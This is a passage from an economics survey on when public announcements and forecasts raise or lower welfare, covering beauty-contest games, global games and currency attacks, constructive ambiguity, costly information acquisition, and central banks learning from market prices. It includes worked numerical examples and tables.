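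The second condition can fail even when a is zero. Suppose each unit of investment returns 10 + b, where b is 6 or 14 with equal chances, and three quarters of b comes out of other firms' profits. Firms that do not know b invest 20 and earn 50 on average. Firms that know b invest 16 when it is 6 and 24 when it is 14. They earn 56 and 36 respectively, an average of 46. Average earnings fall because firms that know b invest most when their investment harms others most. In Angeletos and Pavan's version of this example, learning about b does harm whenever more than half of it comes out of other firms' profits, and private information is as harmful as public information.

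They suggest that this may matter more for central banks than the argument about coordination. If booms and recessions mostly reflect changes in firms' market power or other distortions, helping markets predict those changes could lower welfare. This is a conjecture, and they do not show that business cycles have these causes.

### Setting prices

Hellwig applied a similar test to price-setting, where central banks' forecasts also matter. In this model, firms with some market power choose their prices before they know how much money households will have to spend. Each firm wants its price to be close to the average and has both a private and a public signal about the money supply.

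Better public information can again make total output more volatile, but it always brings prices closer together. This is valuable because differences in price that reflect only firms' mistakes send customers to the wrong products. Some firms end up producing too much and others too little. The damage depends on how readily customers switch. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, s, which is roughly the percentage by which a product's sales fall, relative to other products, when its relative price rises by 1%. In the notation used here, Hellwig's result for the loss is proportional to

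(P + s(1 − a)Q) / (P + (1 − a)Q)²

where P includes what everyone knows from the previous period. Since s is above 1, this always falls as P rises. The efficient degree of coordination, 1 − (1 − a)/s, is above a. With a = 0.5, s = 5 and P = Q = 1, firms give public information a weight of 0.67, and the planner would want 0.91.

In this model, a little private information is worse than none if s is above 2. With a = 0.5, s = 5 and P = 1, the loss is 1 when firms have no private information. It rises to 1.56 when Q reaches 1.2 and returns to 1 only when Q reaches 6. Each firm sets its own price more accurately by using its private signal, but this makes the average price harder for other firms to predict, and the firm ignores that effect.

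This is nearly the reverse of Morris and Shin's result, although the firms behave as their model predicts. Hellwig points out that Morris and Shin's conclusion returns if welfare is judged only by inflation and total output, as in many older models of monetary policy. That measure leaves out the differences between individual prices, which cause most of the welfare loss here. But Hellwig's model assumes that the distortion from firms' market power stays constant over the business cycle, so it does not address Angeletos and Pavan's concern about information that helps firms exploit others.

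### Competing in quantities

Firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make, like the two manufacturers described earlier, want to make less when others make more, so a is negative. If they all hear the same good news about demand, they expand together and drive the price down. A firm that learns the news privately can expand while the others do not. Angeletos and Pavan find that firms trying to maximise their combined profits should rely even more on private information than they already do.

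The effect of information on profits depends on how many firms there are. Ui and Yoshizawa show this for firms with constant costs that face a straight-line demand curve of uncertain height. With two firms, better public or private information always raises expected total profits. With three, better public information can lower them, and with four or more, so can better private information. Ui and Yoshizawa also found an error in Angeletos and Pavan's proof of the claim that better private information always raises profits in a large market of this kind.

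Ui and Yoshizawa found a similar error in Angeletos and Pavan's result for firms that make different products and compete by setting prices. More precise public information does always raise expected profits in this setting, but more precise private information can reduce them. In one of their examples, it does so whenever private signals are less than an eighth as precise as the information all firms share.

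These results count only the benefit to firms. When Ui and Yoshizawa include consumers' benefit in the single-product market, better information of both kinds always raises the expected total benefit, however many firms there are. An industry association and a competition authority could therefore disagree about whether to publish a market forecast, even if they agreed about all its effects.

### A full classification

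Ui and Yoshizawa write welfare as a weighted sum of two kinds of variation in people's actions: dispersion, which is how much actions differ between people, and the variation that people have in common, including the part that correctly follows the fundamentals. More precise information, whether public or private, increases the common variation because people respond more to the fundamentals. Better public information reduces dispersion, but better private information can raise or lower it. The payoffs determine whether each kind of variation is good or bad for the group, and by how much. This gives eight types of game.

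| Type | More precise public information | More precise private information | Best information for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| +I | Always helps | Always helps | Full |
| +II | Helps or hurts | Always helps | Full |
| +III | Helps or hurts | Helps or hurts | Noisy private signals only |
| +IV | Always hurts | Helps or hurts | Noisy private signals only |
| −I | Always hurts | Always hurts | None |
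| −II | Helps or hurts | Always hurts | None |
| −III | Helps or hurts | Helps or hurts | None |
| −IV | Always helps | Helps or hurts | Full |

The investment model is of type +I. The beauty contest is also of type +I if a is 1/2 or less, and of type +II if a is above 1/2. Hellwig's pricing model fits type −IV when s is above 2.

Ui and Yoshizawa give an ordinary example of type −I, in which all information is harmful. Several people contribute to a project that benefits them all, and they are unsure how much a contribution costs. Each person compares the full cost of her contribution with only her own share of the benefit. With four people, total contributions respond to a change in cost four times as strongly as would be best for the group. Better information about the cost makes this overreaction worse, and it lowers welfare whenever there are at least three contributors. If the contributors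 are unsure about the benefit instead, better information always helps.

The classification also shows that a strong desire to match others does not by itself make public information harmful, though it is easy to misread Morris and Shin that way. Ui and Yoshizawa find that if a rises towards 1 and the rest of the payoffs stay the same, a game usually becomes type +I. In the beauty contest, public information is harmful because raising a also increases how much people gain at each other's expense.

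### When some people matter more than others

In all these games, everyone wants to match the same average, but in practice a firm may care only about matching two suppliers. Murayama (2020), in *Social Value of Information in Networked Economies*, gives each person her own set of people to match. Each person loses by being wrong about the fundamentals and by acting differently from those people. Welfare counts both losses, so Morris and Shin's reason why public information can do harm does not apply. If everyone puts the same total weight on matching others, public information always helps, and it helps more when that weight is higher.

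Unequal positions can reverse this. In an example from *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Bob and Carol care mostly about matching each other, while Ann cares mostly about being right but also wants to match Bob. Suppose Bob and Carol each put a weight of 0.95 on matching the other, Ann puts 0.2 on matching Bob, and each private signal is 19 times as precise as the public one. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of 0.05. Bob and Carol each give it 0.51 because they expect the other to use it, and Ann gives it 0.15.

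If private signals have a precision of 1, publishing cuts Bob's and Carol's losses from 1.95 to 0.71 each. Ann's loss rises from 1.2 to 1.61 because Bob now follows the public signal, which is very noisy, and she has to choose between matching him and staying close to the facts. She could ignore the public signal, but Bob would still use it. The three of them are still better off as a group, but the group would be worse off if it had seven people in Ann's position instead of one.

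In this three-person network, publishing can hurt Ann only if private signals are more than about four times as precise as the public one. Svensson doubted that official information is ever that poor. His doubt applies here too, but less strongly, because his own bound was eight times. For the group as a whole to be harmed, there must also be someone who relies heavily on the public signal and whom many others try to match, with weights on that person that add up to more than 1. The group cannot be harmed if every tie is equally strong in both directions.

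Strengthening everyone's ties equally makes public information more valuable, while strengthening them mainly within a small central group can make it harmful. The group needs at least two members for this to happen, since Bob overreacts only because Carol does. Murayama finds that if everyone follows a single leader who is not trying to match anybody, public information cannot hurt an authority that cares only about how close people's actions are to the facts.

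Private information can also hurt some people. Suppose Ann cares only about matching Bob, and Bob cares only about being right. If they have only a public signal, both follow it and Ann matches Bob perfectly. If Bob also gets a private signal, he uses it, so Ann can no longer tell exactly what he will do.

People on the edge of a network may even withhold useful information. If Ann held the only copy of a report, she might not publish it, because Bob and Carol would then rely on it more than she would like. Her silence could hurt the group, since she ignores how much the report would help Bob and Carol coordinate. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* suggests that public disclosure is riskier in markets where dealers trade directly with each other, which often have a small, tightly connected centre, than in networks of suppliers and manufacturers, where the largest firms tend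 to have few links with one another.

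## When investment pays only if enough others invest: how clear information makes collapse possible

Unlike the smooth investment model, the electric bus case has two equilibria. Angeletos and Pavan built a second model for such cases. In it, a more accurate public signal can make it possible for investment to collapse when it couldn't before.

### A bonus for investing together

Each person in a large population either invests or does nothing. Investing costs 1 and returns the fundamentals, plus a bonus of 1 if at least half the population invests. If the fundamentals are 0.6, an investor gains 0.6 when enough others invest and loses 0.4 otherwise.

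Investing pays whatever others do when the fundamentals are above 1, and never pays when they are below 0. Between 0 and 1, the best choice depends on what others will do, and if the fundamentals are common knowledge there are two equilibria. Either everyone invests and each person gains 0.6, or nobody invests and each person gets nothing, which is a coordination failure. Knowing the fundamentals exactly does not help people predict which will happen.

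### How private doubts can leave only one outcome

Van Damme and Carlsson showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that small private errors in players' views of the payoffs can remove this ambiguity. They call games with such errors global games. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through one of their examples, which has the same payoffs as above but only two firms. A firm gains an amount equal to the fundamentals if both invest and loses 1 minus the fundamentals if it invests alone. Each firm has only a private signal.

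Suppose the private signals have a precision of 1. A firm whose signal is below 0 will not invest, because it expects to lose money even if the other firm invests. A firm with a signal of 0.2 expects with 44% probability that the other firm's signal is below 0, in which case the other firm will stay out. Its expected gain from investing is therefore at most 0.2 − 0.44, which is negative, so it stays out too. The same reasoning rules out investment at every signal below 0.39. Each firm can work this out about the other, which rules out investment below 0.48, then below 0.49, and so on up to 0.5. Firms with signals above 1 will certainly invest, and similar reasoning down from there shows that firms invest at every signal above 0.5.

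Only one pattern of behaviour survives, in which a firm invests if its signal is above 0.5. More accurate signals make the chain of reasoning longer, but it still ends at 0.5. This is because a firm whose signal is at the cutoff thinks the other firm's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. It therefore sees an even chance that the other will invest, and at those odds investing is worthwhile only if the fundamentals are above 0.5. Game theorists call the choice that does better at even odds risk-dominant. In the large population, a person at the cutoff also sees an even chance that at least half will invest, so her cutoff is 0.5.

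*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) used this method to study governments that hold their exchange rate above its market level. Speculators can sell the currency, hoping to buy it back for less if the government gives up. Defending the rate costs the government more when more speculators attack and when the economy is weaker. If the economy is weak enough, the government gives up even without an attack. If it is strong enough, the currency would fall too little for speculators to cover their costs even if the government gave up. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack", and an attack succeeds if enough speculators join it.

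Suppose the government holds the exchange rate at 100 and an attack costs each speculator 5. If everyone knows the fundamentals, a joint attack can pay whenever the currency would otherwise trade below 95. If each speculator instead observes the fundamentals with a very small private error, the speculator at the cutoff sees an even chance of success, so the expected fall in the currency must be at least twice the cost. Speculators then attack only if the currency would trade below 90. If the cost of attacking rises to 6, this threshold drops to 88. A model with two equilibria could not have produced this prediction, because it does not determine when speculators attack. Morris and Shin point out that European currencies were ripe for attack for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s.

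Even tiny errors in signals matter because they prevent common knowledge. Suppose the government is sure to give up when the fundamentals are below 20, and no signal is wrong by more than 1. A speculator with a signal above 21 knows that the fundamentals are above 20. To know that everyone else knows this, she needs a signal above 23, because other people's signals can be 2 lower than hers. Each further layer of "everyone knows" takes another 2 points, so even a signal of 50 gives her only fifteen layers, while common knowledge needs infinitely many. According to Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, speculators also cannot get the second equilibrium back by reacting to some unrelated public event.

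### How accurate the public signal has to be

A public signal gives people back some of the common knowledge that private errors take away. In Angeletos and Pavan's model, each person now combines the public forecast with her own signal in the usual way, and invests if her private signal is above some cutoff. Half of the private signals are higher than the fundamentals, so at least half of the population invests whenever the fundamentals are at or above the cutoff. A person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, which requires

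her estimate of the fundamentals + probability that the fundamentals are above the cutoff = 1

Now imagine a higher cutoff. The person at the cutoff has a better private signal, so her estimate rises by Q/(P + Q) for each unit. But the forecast has not changed, so she thinks it less likely that the fundamentals reach the new cutoff and that enough others will invest. This probability falls by at most P/√(2π(P + Q)) for each unit, where √(2π), about 2.51, comes from the height of the normal curve at its peak. If the gain is always larger than the fall, the left-hand side rises steadily and only one cutoff can satisfy the equation. If the fall can be larger, some forecasts allow three cutoffs. The middle one is unstable, because a slight change in what people expect moves them away from it, which leaves two. Two outcomes are therefore possible when

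P/Q > √(2π) / √(P + Q)

With Q = 1, this happens once P passes about 1.57, and with Q = 4, once P passes about 3.63. More precise private signals raise the threshold because they give people more reason to act on information that others cannot see. But the threshold rises more slowly than Q. If Q is 10,000, a public precision of about 248 is enough, even though each private signal is then 40 times as precise as the public one. Svensson's reassurance that only a very inaccurate public signal could do harm in the beauty contest does not apply to this model, because here the risk comes from an accurate public signal.

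The table shows what happens with Q = 1 and a public forecast of 0.5. The third column assumes that the forecast is correct.

| Public precision P | Private signal needed to invest | Share who invest | Forecasts that allow two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 2 | −0.8 or 1.8 | 90% or 10% | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 3 | −1.5 or 2.5 | 98% or 2% | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 11 | −5.5 or 6.5 | Nearly all or nearly none | 0.07 to 0.93 |

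At P = 1, people rely heavily on their own signals and half of them invest. At P = 11, they can be almost sure what everyone else believes about the fundamentals. If they expect others to invest, they will too unless their private signal is below −5.5, and hardly anyone will have a signal that low. If they expect others to hold back, they will invest only if their signal is above 6.5. The forecast is the same in every row, and greater precision has only made it easier for people to act together, whether they invest or hold back. Greater precision also widens the range of forecasts that allow two outcomes, which approaches the whole range from 0 to 1 as the forecast becomes perfect.

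The same thing can happen if people merely share more of the information they already have. If total precision stays at 1, two outcomes become possible once about 71% of that precision comes from public information.

Investment can also fall sharply when there is only one equilibrium. With P = 1.5, just below the threshold, and a forecast of 0.5, people invest if their private signals are above 0.5. If the forecast slips to 0.45, the cutoff jumps to 1.3, and the share who invest when the fundamentals are 0.5 drops from 50% to 21%. The bad news about fundamentals alone would have raised the cutoff by only 0.075, and the rest of the increase comes from people expecting others to hold back. In their survey, Morris and Shin call this extra effect the publicity multiplier and find that it is largest just before a second equilibrium appears. Keeping P below the threshold therefore doesn't fully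 protect a government from a sharp fall in investment.

### Constructive ambiguity

Angeletos and Pavan find that how precise a government should make its forecasts depends on which outcome people settle on when both are possible. If they settle on the good one, the government should reveal the fundamentals exactly, since everyone will then invest whenever investing together pays. If they settle on the bad one, perfect information means that nobody invests unless the fundamentals are above 1. The best precision is then at the threshold, the highest level that doesn't allow a second outcome. Angeletos and Pavan call this deliberate vagueness ["constructive ambiguity"].

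Their evidence for full transparency is stronger than their evidence for vagueness. The result on full transparency follows directly from the model, because the good equilibrium under perfect public information is the best possible outcome. The result on vagueness rests on numerical simulations, because they could not derive a general formula for welfare at lower levels of precision. The pattern held in many simulations, but mainly for middling fundamentals, since precision makes little difference when fundamentals are very good or very bad.

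The simulations also assume that people settle on the same outcome every time. If they sometimes settle on one and sometimes on the other, the government has to compare a gamble with a safer middle course. For Q = 1, the next table compares the payoffs under full transparency with the average payoff under a forecast of threshold precision, taken over all the errors the forecast might contain.

| Fundamentals | Payoff at threshold precision | Full transparency, good outcome | Full transparency, bad outcome | Chance of good outcome needed for full transparency to be better |
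|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0 | 52% |

Vagueness does harm because a forecast of threshold precision is often wrong. When the fundamentals are 0.5, such a forecast leads to too little investment half the time, and the people who did invest lose money. Full transparency is therefore better even if people are slightly more likely than not to settle on the bad outcome. When the fundamentals are 0.6, full transparency is better only if the odds of the good outcome are slightly better than even, because investment is then also more likely to succeed under a vague forecast.

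### Which outcome will people settle on?

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, doubt that people will choose the good outcome just because everyone prefers it and would agree on it if they could talk. They ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. They think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. In Angeletos and Pavan's model, this bet corresponds to fundamentals of 0.1. At fundamentals of 0.9, you would win $90,000 or lose $10,000, and it is hard to imagine many people declining. It therefore seems doubtful that people would always choose the good outcome when fundamentals are low, or always the bad one when they are high.

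Risk dominance is a more plausible guide. If people followed it under full transparency, everyone would invest when the fundamentals were above 0.5 and nobody would when they were below. When the fundamentals were 0.6, people would get 0.6, compared with 0.31 under a forecast of threshold precision. When the fundamentals were 0.4, they would get nothing, compared with 0.16 under that forecast. If those two cases were equally likely, full transparency would yield 0.30 on average and the vaguer forecast about 0.23. Constructive ambiguity would be worthwhile only if people were more pessimistic and expected others to hold back even when investing is the better bet at even odds.

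But risk dominance is well supported only for two players. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several theories of how people choose between equilibria and find that they generally disagree about larger groups. Suppose ten partners each choose between a safe payoff and a project that pays 1 if all ten join and nothing otherwise. The global-game method predicts that they will join only if the safe payoff is below 0.1. A partner at the cutoff thinks she is equally likely to hold any rank in optimism within the group, so she sees only a one in ten chance that all the others are more optimistic than she is. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's version of risk dominance gives a threshold of about 0.18, and a rule suggested by Werner Güth gives 0.5. In Angeletos and Pavan's model, where half of the population is enough, all three give the same threshold, fundamentals of 0.5. The disagreement matters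 more for projects that need nearly everyone.

Harsanyi and Selten's full theory uses risk dominance, but when one equilibrium is better for everyone, the theory selects that one. They knew that this rule was open to question.

Morris and Shin's currency model raises the same problem. They concluded from it that governments should make prominent public announcements, because a crisis can start when speculators doubt what others believe about a sound economy. They cited the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso, which they thought worked more through its publicity than through the money. This advice does not follow from their theorem. If an announcement makes it common knowledge that a currency is in the range where it is ripe for attack, attack and no attack are both equilibria again. Announcing good news is safe only if the news is good enough to make an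 attack unprofitable, or if speculators can be relied on not to attack. A rescue package also differs from an announcement because it gives the government more money to defend the currency.

Galvão and Shalders (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication*, added public announcements to the currency model and assumed that the central bank plans for the worst equilibrium. In that equilibrium, if the bank reveals the fundamentals exactly, speculators attack whenever a successful attack would be profitable. In the earlier example, they would attack if the currency would trade below 95, rather than below 90. The bank does better by announcing only whether the fundamentals are above or below a well-chosen threshold, provided it commits to this rule before seeing the data. Planning for the worst is a reasonable precaution for a bank that could not survive a successful attack,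 but it doesn't show that the worst will happen, and it ignores the times when speculators would have left the currency alone under full disclosure.

To choose the right precision, a government therefore needs to know how people will behave when two outcomes are possible, which the model does not determine. Angeletos and Pavan acknowledge that the best level of transparency depends on market expectations. Their result is most useful where there is a record of how people behaved in similar situations.

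### Market prices as public signals

Constructive ambiguity also depends on the government controlling how much people know in common, which it often doesn't, because people can watch markets and each other. During 2001, before Argentina devalued its currency and stopped paying its debts, newspapers reported a steady fall in bank deposits and in the forward price of the peso, and people making important decisions followed both closely.

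In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning model people who trade a financial asset before deciding whether to attack a currency. The asset's value depends on the fundamentals, so traders buy more of it if their private signals are good. The price therefore reflects everyone's private information, but imprecisely, because supply also changes randomly. Everyone can see the price, so it is a public signal.

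If traders have better private signals, they trade on them more aggressively, and the price follows the fundamentals more closely. In the simplest version of the model, the precision of the price rises with the square of the precision of private signals, so doubling the precision of private signals makes the price four times as precise. Better private signals therefore eventually bring the second outcome back when the public signal is a price, whereas they eventually leave a single outcome when the public signal has fixed precision.

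In their model, an attack needs more participants when the fundamentals are stronger, and two outcomes are possible when P/√Q is above √(2π), where P is the precision of public information and Q is the precision of private signals. If P stays at 3, two outcomes are possible only when Q is below about 1.43. If P comes from a price and equals Q², they are possible only when Q is above about 1.85. The same result can arise without a financial market. Suppose a talk show invites N people at random to reveal their private signals to the whole population. The broadcast is a public signal with precision N × Q, which rises fast enough with Q to make two outcomes possible again. Much the same happens if people can see roughly how many others are attacking.

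The price can have more than one equilibrium if the asset's value depends on whether the attack succeeds. A high price discourages people from attacking, which makes the asset more valuable and justifies the price. A low price can be self-fulfilling in the same way. Angeletos and Werning also find that less noise can make the outcome more sensitive to random changes in supply even when there is only one equilibrium.

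These results do not fully hold if the asset's value also depends on factors unrelated to the fundamentals. Traders then face a risk that their private signals cannot reduce, and the price never becomes very precise. In the version where the attack does not affect the asset's value, there is again a single outcome once private signals are accurate enough. Angeletos and Werning's main point still holds, because better private information makes the price more informative even in this case. If a government keeps its forecast secret, the price in an active market may therefore reveal similar information.

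A government can also reveal information by acting. In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, Lukyanov (2025) considers a policymaker who can make an attack less attractive, for example by raising its cost. Speculators learn something from the policymaker's decision to do so. When their own information is fairly imprecise, this signalling helps the policymaker if the fundamentals are strong and hurts if they are weak.

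### When vaguer information causes crises, and when it prevents them

Even when there is only one equilibrium, the precision of information affects how often crises happen. Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, find that more precise information can make crises more or less frequent, depending on how payoffs vary with the fundamentals.

In a currency attack, a speculator who fails loses only the cost of attacking, however strong the economy is. A speculator who succeeds gains more if the economy is weaker, because the currency falls further. Suppose the loss is 5, and the gain is 4 plus the number of units by which the fundamentals are below the level at which the government stops defending the currency. If a speculator thinks the fundamentals are equally likely to be 1 unit above or below that level, she has an equal chance of losing 5 or gaining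 5, so she is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. If her information is less precise and she thinks they are equally likely to be 3 units above or below, she could lose 5 or gain 7, so she attacks. Less precise private information therefore makes currency attacks more likely.

In a standard model of bank runs, the effect is the opposite. A depositor who leaves her money in a bank that survives earns more if the bank's investments do well, but if the bank fails, her loss from waiting does not depend on how bad those investments were. Suppose that withdrawing early saves her 5 if the bank fails and costs her 4 plus the distance above the line if it survives. With the precise information she is again indifferent, but with the vaguer information she would save 5 or give up 7, so she leaves her money in the bank. In Iachan and Nenov's basic model, where people start with no shared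 information, the precision of private information does not affect how often crises happen if neither payoff varies with the fundamentals.

When people also have a public signal, the share of their information that is public matters as well as its overall accuracy. Iachan and Nenov separate these two effects in the case where private signals are much more precise than the public one. Overall accuracy has the same effect as before. Making more of the information public leads to fewer crises if the shared view of the fundamentals is good, and more if it is bad. A regulator could therefore calm depositors by publicising good news about a sound bank, but could start a run by publicising equally accurate bad news about a weak one.

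Fewer crises do not always mean higher welfare. More precise private information also helps people avoid individual mistakes, such as leaving money in a bank that is about to fail, and Iachan and Nenov count this as a separate benefit. An experiment by Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021), *Information quality and regime change*, casts doubt on their prediction about behaviour. Vaguer private information should have led to more attacks in the game it tested, but it made people more cautious instead.

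## How public information reduces what people find out for themselves

In the models so far, each person's private information has a fixed precision, and disclosure changes only how people use it. But a bus firm that can read a good official forecast may cancel its own market research. It may also follow the forecast so closely that anyone watching its orders learns little about its customers. And if the ministry and the firm relied on the same mistaken expert, the forecast will repeat an error the firm has already made.

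### Cancelling the market research

Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, builds on a version of the beauty contest by Luca Colombo and Gianluca Femminis. People first decide how much research to do and then play the game as before. Suppose each unit of private precision costs c. A person's private error adds (1 − w)²/Q to her own expected loss, where w is the weight on the public signal, so one more unit of precision saves her (1 − w)²/Q². She stops when this equals c. Putting in the equilibrium weight gives

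private precision Q = 1/√c − P/(1 − a)

Each unit of public precision therefore displaces 1/(1 − a) units of private precision. The table shows the results for a = 3/4 and c = 0.04. Research costs are subtracted from people's payoffs, so the squared error must keep its original weight in those payoffs, 1 − a, which is 1/4 here.

| Public precision P | Private precision Q | Average squared error | Research cost | Total loss |
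|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The average squared error more than triples, yet people are better off, because they were already doing too much research. With no public signal, better research brings a person closer to the fundamentals and to other people. The second gain comes at others' expense and, with a = 3/4, makes up three quarters of her total gain. The group would do best with a private precision of 2.5, half of what people choose.

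Colombo and Femminis found that when research has a constant cost per unit, public information always raises welfare, as long as it is cheaper to produce than private information. Ui proves that a constant cost per unit is the only case in which public information is sure to help. If each unit of research costs more than the last, people cut back less when public information improves, so they save less, and the harm from giving the public signal too much weight can exceed the saving. When the cost rises with the square of precision, public information can do harm if a is above 3/4. When it rises with the cube, the threshold is 2/3, and for steeper costs it approaches 1/2, the threshold in Morris and Shin's original model.

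Even where public information can do harm, people's ability to cut back on their own research makes harm much less likely. Suppose a = 0.9 and research costs Q²/2, so people choose Q = 1 when there is no public signal. If Q stayed at 1, a public signal would need a precision of 0.8 to be better than no signal, but if people can reduce their research, a precision of about 0.1 is enough.

Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, extended the analysis to the wider family of games covered by Angeletos and Pavan's welfare test. They found that people who use their information efficiently may still collect the wrong amount of it, because each person ignores how her extra accuracy affects others. They also gave a condition under which public information that helps when research is fixed must still help when people choose how much research to do. According to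 Ui, the beauty contest meets this condition. In that game, letting people choose how much research to do can therefore turn a harmful announcement into a helpful one, but never the reverse.

That conclusion depends on what kind of research people do. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) models people who can investigate what others are likely to do as well as the fundamentals, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty they remove. Halving an error variance therefore costs the same whatever its initial size. Public information replaces private information one for one if nobody cares what others do. With complementarity, people give up more private information than they receive in public information, so they know less in total.

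When people choose how much to find out for themselves, public information is more likely to do harm in the beauty contest than when private information is fixed. It can also lower total profits in Angeletos and Pavan's investment model if complementarity is strong, although it always helps in that model when private information is fixed. Some disclosure is still always better than none, because people who know very little spend so much on research. In the investment model, revealing everything is best.

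Traders in financial markets can also gather too much information. Rahi and Zigrand (2018), in *Information acquisition, price informativeness, and welfare*, study traders who value an asset differently and learn from its price. When their private signals are noisy, discouraging them from gathering information can make everyone better off.

*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition? It's a Matter of Timing* reports an experiment on whether people stop looking for information when they can get some free. Participants received free information before deciding whether to acquire more, after deciding, or half before and half after. This tests the simplest part of the argument, in which each person decides for herself. The larger displacement that Ui predicts arises only when people also want to match each other.

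### Wanting to know what others know

People also choose what to learn about. Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006), in *Knowing What Others Know*, find that when people want to act alike, a piece of information becomes more valuable to each person as more of the others acquire it.

Suppose firms share an estimate of demand with an error variance of 1, and each can buy a report that reveals demand exactly. Each firm loses when its action is far from demand or from the average action, with equal weight on each (a = 0.5). If no other firm buys the report, the average action does not respond to demand. A firm that bought the report would then move its action only halfway towards true demand, and the report would be worth 0.25 to it. If all the others buy it, the average action follows demand exactly and the report is worth 1. At a price of 0.4, there are two equilibria, one in which every firm buys and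 one in which none does. Each firm loses 0.4 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so firms may fail to coordinate on buying the report even though they would all be better off if they did. A ministry would solve this problem by publishing the report.

The second equilibrium disappears if each firm does separate research and can do slightly more or less of it, but returns when firms draw on a common source. Hellwig and Veldkamp imagine a newspaper that everyone reads from the beginning, stopping wherever they like. An article that others have read helps a person predict their actions, so with a = 0.5 it is worth four times as much as an equally informative article that others stopped before reaching. People therefore tend to stop where others stop, and many different stopping points are equilibria. Hellwig and Veldkamp conclude that different beliefs are hard to sustain when people want to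 act alike.

### Prices that teach less

Private information helps other people only if it affects something they can see, such as a price. When people follow an announcement instead of their own information, prices reflect less of that private information. Earlier writers had noticed this, but in their models an announcement still left people better informed. Amador and Weill (2008), in *Learning from Prices*, found a case in which an announcement leaves people knowing less.

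In the model, households in many places see prices across the whole economy. Prices are high when goods are costly to produce or when the money supply is large, and each household has some private information about both. Households need to know about costs to decide how much to work. If they give their private information a weight of A, a one-unit rise in costs raises the average price by A units, while a one-unit rise in the money supply raises it by one unit. Prices are therefore a better guide to costs when A is higher.

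An announcement about the money supply makes it easier to work out costs from prices. But households then rely less on their private information, so A falls and prices reflect costs less well. Households also get some of their private knowledge by comparing prices with what they privately know about money. This comparison is now less useful too, so they reduce A again, and so on.

Suppose households have private precision of 1 about costs and 9 about money, and no public information about either. After they see prices, the total precision of their knowledge of costs is 10. If the government publishes a signal about money that is as precise as each household's own, the total drops to 6.9. It falls to a minimum of 6 when the public signal has a precision of 36, and returns to 10 only when that precision reaches 720, or 80 times that of a household's own information about money. Svensson's conclusion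 that a public signal as precise as a private one must be better than no public signal does not apply here. The harm arises because households ignore how much acting on their own information helps others learn from prices, not because they want to match one another.

The published version, *Learning from Prices* (2010), concludes that a government should release all of its information or none of it. The earlier version gives more useful guidance on which facts to publish. When several shocks affect prices, a government should always reveal a shock that it knows exactly. It can also safely publish noisy information on subjects about which households have no private information for the announcement to displace. Publishing a noisy statistic is risky when people already know a good deal about the subject from their own experience.

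Amador and Weill point out that their theory can be tested, because it predicts that publishing economic statistics can make people's forecasts less accurate. Testing this prediction would not require knowing how much people value coordination. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test it.

### The central bank's own reflection

A central bank also learns from markets, and its announcements can make them less informative. Morris and Shin (2005) warn in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* that the better a bank is at shaping beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection" in the economy.

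In their model, the fundamentals change a little each period, and the bank estimates them from a noisy measure of what people did in the previous period. Suppose a = 0.85, private signals have a precision of 1, and the bank measures the average action with a precision of 5. The bank's estimates then have a precision of about 0.85 if it keeps them secret, but only about 0.43 if it publishes them. When the estimates are published, people partly follow them, so the average action changes by only about a quarter of a unit when the fundamentals change by one unit. The bank can subtract the effect of its own announcement, but it still has to detect a much smaller response through the same noise. Even with a = 0, publishing would lower the precision to about 0.71.

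The loss would disappear if the bank could measure people's actions exactly, so better economic statistics are an alternative to secrecy. People also learn from the announcement, and Morris and Shin did not work out whether that gain is larger than the bank's loss.

Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, add that a central bank can cause the same problem by promising to follow the market. If traders mainly want to predict the bank's next decision and the bank takes guidance from traders, both end up relying on whatever view is fashionable. In one example, traders give their own information a weight of 0.67 if the bank ignores the market. The bank does best by giving the market a weight of 0.63 in its decisions, and traders then give their own information a weight of 0.42. The bank still gains from following the market, but it should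 do so less than it would if traders' behaviour were fixed.

The evidence for this is indirect. After October 1979, when the Federal Reserve began to emphasise growth in the money supply, markets reacted much more strongly to the weekly money figures. Morris and Shin cite a finding that the variance of the change in the three-month Treasury bill yield around the announcements rose more than thirtyfold. Traders had good reason to react, since the Fed was acting on those figures, and their stronger reaction does not show that the Fed learned less from the market. Morris and Shin call their argument "conjectural and speculative" because it is hard to observe whether a central bank's information has got worse.

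Morris and Shin's later example is inflation swaps, contracts in which one side makes fixed payments and the other pays according to actual inflation. Central banks use swap prices to judge how much inflation investors expect. These prices began to move in step with ordinary bond yields, especially after 2014, perhaps because traders were anticipating how the central bank would respond to swap prices. Morris and Shin acknowledge that low yields may instead have made the fixed payments more attractive to investors who would otherwise have bought bonds.

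### An announcement that repeats a shared error

In their reply to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Hui Tong considered a central bank that makes some of the same mistakes as everyone else. Suppose two people have read the same newspaper article about the economy. Each also has her own source, and her signal is the average of the article and that source. The central bank has read the article too, and has an independent source. Each source, including the article, has an error variance of 1.

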